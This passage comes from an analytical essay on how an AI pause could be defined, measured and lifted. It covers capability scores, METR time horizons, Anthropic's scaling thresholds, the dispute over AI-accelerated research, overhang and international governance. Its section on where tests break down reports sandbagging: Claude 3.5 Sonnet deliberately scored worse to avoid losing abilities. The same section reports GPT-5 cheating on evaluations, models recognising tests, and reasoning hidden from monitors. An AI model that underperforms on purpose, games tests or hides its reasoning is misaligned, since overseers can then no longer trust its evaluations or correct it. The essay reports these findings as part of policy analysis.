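| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

If this score defined "more powerful than GPT-4", the limit would be 27%. That limit is usable, but the pause would also cover some models that reason no better than GPT-4. For example, a model with GPT-4's text abilities and GPT-5's vision and hearing would score 37%.

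The total also depends on how testers combine the domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that with a simple average, a high score in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero on long-term memory. GPT-4 would also get zero, so a rule based on the geometric mean would not count GPT-5 as more powerful.

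The scale is less useful for superintelligence because it stops at the level of an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out any "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude would add nothing to its score. A legislature could ban any system that reaches 100%, but that would ban AGI, which is stricter than what the Statement calls for.

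### Task length

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and also times people doing the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human expert time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7 should complete 85% of tasks that take an expert one hour, and 27% of those that take 48 hours. The horizon measures the expert's working time, not the model's, which may be only a few minutes.

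Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. "More powerful than GPT-4" could mean a horizon above 4 minutes. There would rarely be doubt about whether a recent model exceeds that threshold, since GPT-5's horizon is 45 times as long as GPT-4's. But the tasks used to measure horizons are mostly in software, so this rule would not cover a specialised program for designing toxins.

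No time horizon corresponds to superintelligence, because the scale covers only tasks that people can finish. Proving the Riemann hypothesis has no length on it, since no one has done it. A one-year horizon would be alarming, but a machine with that horizon would complete only half of the projects that a good programmer could complete in a year.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds.

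| Threshold | What puts a system over it |
|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | It significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | It lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
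| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | It can replace, or dramatically accelerate, large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy or AI |

These thresholds suit anyone who reads "more powerful than GPT-4" as "more dangerous than GPT-4". However, the threshold for misaligned AI depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. An unchanged model could cross it because a company gave it more access, so testing the model alone could not show whether it had crossed the threshold.

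Automated research is the best available substitute for "superintelligence". Anthropic's models would meet that threshold, for example, if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. This test specifies the people, the work and the budget, which the usual definitions of superintelligence leave open. A system that passed it would not yet be a superintelligence, but it might soon build one, according to I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines.

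### Where tests break down

Tests stop being useful as a criterion when models can do their hardest tasks. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could not find the point at which it usually fails. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. If a law had set the limit at 40 hours, nobody could have shown whether either model was over it.

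Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. A set of 50 would cost at least $400,000, which is still far less than training a frontier model costs. Finding experienced programmers who can spend four weeks on a test is probably harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best research tasks also no longer separate strong models from weaker ones, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so the company was less confident in its "low" rating for automated research.

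Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, but the best models scored under 1% on it in March 2026. In November, the test's organiser, ARC Prize, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A rule that covered every system scoring above 75% on the standard setup would cover Fable 5.2 but not Astra, although Astra can solve the whole test with the adapted setup. The best known setup seems right for a pause, because the danger depends on what a system can do under good conditions. But someone might find a better setup after the test.

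The amount of compute used to run the model has a similar effect. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. His figure is a rough impression, but even a much smaller difference could make a public test underestimate what the company can do with the same model.

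Models may also do worse on purpose. In a 2024 experiment, the evaluator Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with documents suggesting that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about a third. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this behaviour in GPT-5, in which an AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, but it also found many cases of cheating, which makes a score too high. Checking written reasoning works less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. One limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists for August is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

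Finally, the results come late. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, about three months after the model went on sale. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied partly on newer evidence, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. That evidence existed only because people were already using the model, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to allow the training.

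### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also be met while people still do much of the work. The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall ability, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

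Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, together equivalent to nine times as much compute. Doubling that rate would be equivalent to using 9 × 9, or 81, times as much compute, rather than 18 times.

METR warned in its May review that Anthropic's argument overlooked large accelerations short of full automation. It also criticised a staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a negative one. In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely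 too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible".

METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

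On the same day, 5 November, METR published a broader study based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table lists the main figures, which come from Brinsa and from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

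| What the figure measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Trend in Anthropic's internal capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The trend with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
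| Employees' own estimates of their personal productivity | About 12 times |

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so its position also appeared in its prospectus, and Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the second, on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the third version of the prospectus, a day later, it declared the threshold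 met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current ones.

### How the wording decided the result

The words "or expect" settled the matter. If the policy had said only "observe", the answer might still be open, since reasonable analyses of the same data give figures above and below two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study and was giving a personal view.

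A rule that requires observation takes effect late. METR published its view of the July models 16 weeks after the date in question, and a company moving at twice the normal speed makes about seven months' worth of progress in that time. A rule that allows a decision based on expectation can take effect sooner, but it depends on forecasts. Zinner points out that the prospectus names no future models and gives no size or date for the acceleration it predicts. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

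The baseline is also open to dispute. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, while METR's headline figure uses the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that fairly slow progress before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the fastest sustained progress was 20% faster than the average, a speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

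People may also confuse faster researchers with faster progress. If half of a researcher's work isn't coding, and AI doesn't speed that half up, even instant coding can at most double their output. Readers raised this point when discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR. Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the rate of progress. Some progress comes from more compute rather than better methods, so doubling the overall rate means finding better methods two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Employees' own estimate of 12 is therefore consistent with a doubling of progress, though it came from an informal poll. A law that banned systems able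 to "double research productivity" would apply much earlier than Anthropic's threshold.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to a model or to a company. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's pace. But the strictest promises in Anthropic's policy apply to a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its competitors, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. If Anthropic has met the threshold through its expected pace of progress, but no particular model has crossed it, that might not trigger either promise. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating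 the implications.

### Who decides

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company also writes the threshold, which it revised between its February and August reports. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The company's reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of measuring it, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to verify the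 result.

Outsiders would also have trouble measuring the trend. Mowshowitz observes that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, so a regulator that relied on released products would have missed the best evidence of acceleration.

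The declaration required relatively little of Anthropic. Under its earlier policy, the company would have stopped training at a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported. One executive said unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Meeting the threshold now calls for measures such as closer monitoring of internal AI development and ambitious security research. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks early. Under a binding pause, the incentives would probably reverse, and the same company could argue for using observed rather than expected results, choosing a faster baseline and including its competitors in the index. An outside body would need access to the forecasts and to unreleased models, and it would have to make the final decision itself.

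### Why use tests anyway

Despite these problems, tests measure something much closer to what people fear than a count of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or a loss of 0.75 is. People object to a machine that can help a novice make a pathogen or take over the work of building its successors, and a test can address those abilities directly.

Tests also remain valid when developers change their methods. Test scores showed o3's gains, which did not appear in pretraining loss, and DeepSeek-R1's, which did not appear in training compute. If developers abandoned language models altogether, limits on pretraining loss would become meaningless, while a test of whether a system can design a toxin would still work. It would also apply to a model with new tools, or to thousands of agents working together. Hendrycks and colleagues define their score by abilities instead of a fixed set of questions,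 so that testers can replace outdated tests with better ones.

Most of the failures described above, such as a poor setup, a small budget or a model that holds back, make a system look weaker than it is. A high score is therefore good evidence of an ability, once testers have ruled out cheating and checked that the model had not seen the answers in training. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. This makes tests better suited to bringing systems under a pause than to exempting them.

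### Compute as a trigger for testing

Test results arrive only after training has started, but a developer knows beforehand how much compute a run will use. A law could therefore require anyone planning a run above some number of FLOP to notify a regulator and submit the model to tests, and the results would determine whether the work may continue. The EU's AI Act already does part of this. It requires developers to test models that exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though a bad result does not automatically stop the work.

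A trigger for testing can be much lower than a limit on training, because an unnecessary test only takes some of a developer's time, while an unnecessary ban stops it from building the model. By mid-2025, only 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a manageable number to test. Testing could also start during training. If a developer had to stop for tests each time the compute doubled, a run from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would include about seven rounds of tests. The developer would have to repeat the tests after post-training, which can make a model much more capable with little compute.

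The trigger would still miss small, efficient models such as Microsoft's Phi-4, and it would have to fall as methods improved. At tenfold progress a year, a trigger of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need to drop to 10<sup>22</sup> within two years, which would cover week-long runs on as few as 16 chips. A regulator could add a second trigger based on a quick general test, so that any model above a certain score would have to undergo the slower and more expensive danger tests.

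The law would also have to state what happens when a test gives no clear answer, as with METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. If developers may proceed with such a model, they benefit whenever tests fall behind, which is when models are improving fastest. If they have to wait, the whole industry can move only as fast as testers can write harder tasks. Some supporters of a pause would welcome that, but it would give the few people who write the tests great power over when anyone may continue.

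## How the definition affects the lifting of a pause

Unless a pause is permanent, someone has to decide when it ends. People can judge whether it is safe to resume only if they agree on what they stopped, so a vague definition causes trouble at the end of a pause as well as at the start.

### What the two texts require

The 2023 letter calls for a pause of at least six months and for protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it does not require the pause to last until those protocols exist. A company could have stopped training on 22 March 2023, written no protocols, and resumed on 22 September without breaking the pause. "At least" allows an extension, but the letter does not specify who could order one.

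"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof in criminal trials, and courts generally avoid putting a number on it. If it meant 95% certainty, a system with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe would meet the standard.

The Statement says the prohibition should be "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in. This makes both necessary but not sufficient, so governments could keep the prohibition even with both. The consensus must be that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which is partly a prediction about how developers will behave. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that everyone would use it. If each developer independently had a 95% chance of applying the method correctly, the chance that all of them did would be 86% with three developers and 60% with ten. Scientists could therefore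 agree more easily to lift the prohibition for one closely supervised project than for the whole industry.

Signatories disagree about how safe superintelligence must be. In the launch release, Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them (Hardin). thezvi, who also signed, wants the risk to be very low but not zero, and doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. A reader of thezvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Commercial flight probably meets them now, but only after decades of flights and accident investigations. A prohibition on superintelligence would prevent scientists from gathering similar evidence, so they would have to reach their consensus by studying weaker systems.

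Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns against requiring formal proof or near-unanimity before lifting a pause. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, points out that waiting is dangerous too. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a pause could easily achieve that for at least a few years.

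Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10%, and that research during a pause cuts it by 2 points in the first year, 1 point in the second, half a point in the third, and so on. Someone who requires a cut of 0.75 points a year would end the pause after two years, when the risk is 7%. Someone who requires 0.1 points would end it after five years, at about 6%. In this example the risk never falls below 6%, so scientists would probably never agree that superintelligence was safe, and the Statement's prohibition would be permanent. But real research does not slow so predictably, and a disappointing year might come just before a breakthrough.

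### Measuring a scientific consensus

The simplest way to look for a consensus is to survey scientists. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. Half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 95% certainty, the respondents were evenly split on whether AI already met that standard.

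The survey's wording may have influenced who answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate researchers' concern. A low response rate would also weaken a survey that favoured lifting a pause. If one in seven researchers answered and 90% of those considered superintelligence safe, they would make up only about an eighth of the people asked.

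A survey also needs a list of experts. Employees of the leading companies know the newest models best, but many own shares whose value depends on the answer. University researchers are more independent but usually cannot examine unreleased models.

A panel could solve some of these problems because its members can question developers, read confidential evidence and publish their reasons. Governments already use the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change this way, and their delegates approve its summaries line by line. If a panel on superintelligence worked the same way, a single government could hold up a finding that the technology was safe or unsafe. Majority voting would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how large a majority counts as "broad". If a panel of 20 needed 17 votes, any four members could keep the prohibition in place, so governments would fight over the appointments.

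### Measuring public buy-in

The poll that the institute released with the Statement shows how hard it is to measure public support. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey used the term "Superhuman AI" for systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples that included outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. Respondents also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks.

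*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) explains that its headline figure of 64% combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want the technology. The table separates these two groups. "Ambiguous" is the pollster's label, and the remaining respondents fit none of the groups.

| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
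|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Developers should wait until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Companies should develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 30% who reject superhuman AI outright might not change their minds if scientists declared it safe. If everyone kept the view they gave in the poll, proof of safety would bring support to about 50% (the 34% waiting for it plus the 16% already in favour). Adding the whole ambiguous group would raise that to 66%. A government that defined "strong public buy-in" as a two-thirds majority might therefore never get it, even with a perfect safety record.

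Campaigners can also make the same poll sound more decisive than it is. In the launch release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, but the other 95% include people who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business and people with no clear view.

Respondents rated each policy separately: 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. A person could consistently support both. But among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, the group's most popular policy, so some must have supported two incompatible policies. A poll used to decide whether to lift a pause should make people choose between the options.

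Better information would not necessarily increase support for lifting a pause. In a Bryson Gillette survey that tested what respondents knew about current AI, 79% of the highest scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers.

A vote would carry more authority than a poll, but the Statement does not specify whose public has to agree. The United States has no national referendums, so Congress would have to vote on the public's behalf, and people in other countries would share the danger without having a say. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, calls for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admits that the company did not yet know how to design a process for this.

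### How coverage affects the decision to lift

Every year, a threshold set by a reference model falls further behind what developers could build. In 2023, "more powerful than GPT-4" covered only systems that did not exist yet. If the whole world had kept to that limit until late 2026, lifting it would have allowed, at once, every system between GPT-4 and the best one anyone could then build. The pressure to lift it would also have grown for reasons unrelated to safety, because as training became cheaper, the limit would have restricted universities and small companies too.

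If a pause is defined by a capability level such as "superintelligence", experts have to agree on what the term means before their agreement about safety is meaningful. Suppose 100 experts answer a survey on whether developers can build superintelligence safely. Sixty of them think of a system that automates AI research, and 57 of those answer yes. The other 40 think of a machine that could outplan all of humanity, and only 10 of those answer yes. The 67 yes answers make a two-thirds majority, even though three-quarters of the experts who considered the more dangerous machine thought it was unsafe. The survey would have to describe the system in detail, and a finding that it is safe should lift the prohibition only for similar systems.

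A loophole can also make a pause obsolete before anyone lifts it. Under a limit at GPT-4's training compute, companies could still have built DeepSeek-R1, so by 2025 a regulator might have been debating whether to allow abilities that people could already download. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that does not restrict post-training, better algorithms or chip production. Development might then resume through new methods outside the ban, or because people decide that supporters of the pause had "cried wolf". The essay warns that progress might be much faster than if there had been no pause, with a more intense international race.

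Developers also have a strong reason to argue about coverage instead of safety. Proving that a superintelligence is safe could take decades, but persuading a regulator that a system is not a superintelligence might take one hearing. A company could emphasise the tasks at which its system is worse than humans, or describe a general system as a medical tool. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves less room for such arguments by defining AI very broadly, because a ban that covered only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop another kind of AI. They concede that the definition may be too broad and should not cover harmless software such as spellcheckers. A regulator could also require the developer to prove that a system falls outside the definition, so that doubtful cases stay covered.

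Systems trained before the pause need a separate rule. Under the 2023 letter, a company could have finished a model the day before the pause and released it the day after. If governments announce a pause months in advance, developers have a reason to rush their largest training runs. Companies with powerful older models would also gain from a long pause, because competitors could not catch up. Those competitors would push to lift it early.

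The draft agreement has a separate, lower limit for further training of older models, but an old model can improve without training. Scher and colleagues mention that someone might discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model do much better on an important test. A pause that covers only training would not apply to that model, but a pause defined by ability could, except for copies people had already downloaded.

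### The overhang argument

Critics of a pause often argue that it only stores up progress. Companies keep building chips and researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, so developers can use them all at once when it ends. This stored-up potential is called an overhang. It could be dangerous because AI would improve in one jump instead of in small steps that people can study and adapt to.

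Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows 2.5-fold each year, and methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. After a two-year pause, developers could use about 56 times (2.5² × 3²) as much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. That is slightly less than the increase in raw compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Without the pause, a company that trained a new model every six months would have reached the same point in four steps of about 2.7 times each, and could have studied three intermediate models along the way.

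The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers:

| What continues during a two-year pause | Increase in effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Building chips and research on methods | About 56 times |
| Research on methods only | 9 times |
| Building chips only | About 6 times |
| Neither | None |

A pause that covers only training, like the one in the 2023 letter, allows the largest overhang. The draft agreement would allow a smaller one because it also restricts research. But Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly, because the agreement lets existing chips keep running. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

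Supporters of a pause reply that methods would probably improve more slowly during one, because fewer people would work on them and researchers would have less compute for experiments, as Carlsmith expects. Demand for chips might also fall if nobody could use them for large training runs, although companies would still want them to run existing models.

The overhang alone also does not make superintelligence arrive sooner. If building it takes 1,000 times today's effective compute, growth of 7.5 times a year would get there in about 3.4 years. A two-year pause followed by a complete catch-up would leave that date unchanged, and any slowdown in chips or research would make it later. People would lose the chance to study the models in between. The pause could bring the date forward only if it made the race afterwards faster than it would otherwise have been, as *We're Not Ready* warns.

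Safety research also accumulates during a pause. If researchers use the two years to learn how to monitor and control much stronger systems, a 56-fold jump might be less dangerous than four smaller steps without that knowledge. But they would have to do this research on models built before the pause, and some problems might appear only in stronger ones.

Better methods also limit how long a pause can last. Assuming methods improve almost threefold a year, Carlsmith calculates that a project secretly continuing with 10% of the leader's compute would catch up with the paused leader in a little over two years. With 1%, it would take about four and a half years. If inspectors cannot find such projects, governments may have to lift or tighten the pause before scientists reach any consensus. Carlsmith thinks limits on compute could prevent this for at least a few years, but is much less confident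 that they could do so for decades.

### Lifting in steps

The best way to deal with the overhang is to lift a pause gradually. Carlsmith would keep restrictions in place at every level of development and give developers a realistic way to earn permission for the next level. The standards for permission could change, for example if unapproved projects were catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause that ends when researchers have solved the problem.

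On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something similar in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The post has two principles:

- "There should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people."
- "Progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place."

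Altman said on X that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

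These principles would allow some superintelligence but limit how far it could exceed people, whereas the Statement would prohibit all superintelligence until both conditions are met. OpenAI's position is stricter in another respect. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, proving that a system is aligned would not be enough to lift the limit.

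The words "relative to people" also need a definition, because a person with an AI assistant can do much more than a person without one. If regulators measured the ability of people using the latest assistant, each new model would raise that ability and therefore the limit on the next model. A limit based on what people can understand and check without AI would be more meaningful, but it might hardly rise at all.

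*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is too harsh, because developers would have to stop at a threshold if they could not show adequate safeguards. But Constantin notes that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The post also mentions raising limits but not lowering them. If a model passed the monitoring test and later learned to hide its reasoning, a sensible rule would lower the limit again.

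Lifting a pause in small steps does not guarantee slow progress. OpenAI's models gained 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator that allowed another five points every six months would have permitted slightly faster progress. The steps slow development only if each one requires passing a real test that developers sometimes fail.

Lifting a pause gradually also requires a scale with intermediate points. A regulator can raise a compute limit in small steps, or replace GPT-4 with a slightly stronger reference model. "Superintelligence" has no such points, so lawmakers would have to add thresholds below and above it. If they kept only the Statement's single threshold, they would lift the prohibition all at once for the most dangerous systems ever built.

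### Who decides, and what happens in a disagreement

The proposals differ most in who makes the decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | What must come first | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Laboratories, or governments that impose a moratorium | Six months | No procedure |
| 2025 Statement | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | No procedure, but the prohibition would presumably stay |
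| OpenAI's principles | Society, with no institution named | Adequate safeguards at each threshold | No procedure |
| Carlsmith's model for one country | A government regulator that does not develop AI | A safety case that the regulator accepts | The developer waits |
| Draft agreement | The United States and China | No condition in the draft's articles | The existing limits stay |

Within one country, Carlsmith would have each company send a regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that its next step is safe. The regulator would keep the company's methods secret, as aviation regulators do with aircraft designs, and companies could keep competing. This is much harder between rival countries. An international inspector would need to see an American company's best methods to judge whether its next model was safe, and the United States would worry that they would leak to China. A leak could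 also help hidden projects, which would shorten how long any pause could last. If countries shared everything instead, the leading country would give up its advantage.

Scher and colleagues give the final say to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. A technical body below it can propose new compute limits, based partly on tests of models that developers train under the agreement. Either country can veto a proposed limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

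According to Scher and colleagues, requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models as methods improve, so a country that wants looser limits can veto every reduction and wait. A better rule would lower the limit automatically on a schedule and require consensus to stop a reduction.

Consensus also makes the agreement hard to end. Its duration is unlimited, and the Council has to hold a review conference every three years. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of successful alignment research, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. The articles don't include these conditions, so lifting the restrictions would require both countries to accept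 an amendment or new limits. Either country could keep the pause going indefinitely, even if scientists agreed it was safe to stop.

A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the Council can demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. But a surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, and China sits on the Council. If the United States accused China of disguising general AI training as medical research, which the technical body can exempt from the limits, China could block an inspection of its own site, and the United States could do the same if it were accused.

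The United States could then act alone. The draft lets any member with credible evidence of a violation take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort. The Council reviews these actions only afterwards. A disagreement about whether a system is covered could end in an attack on a data centre, which is a strong reason to define coverage by something both sides can count.

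A country that cannot get the limits changed may also leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could attack its AI projects afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties do not always work. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.
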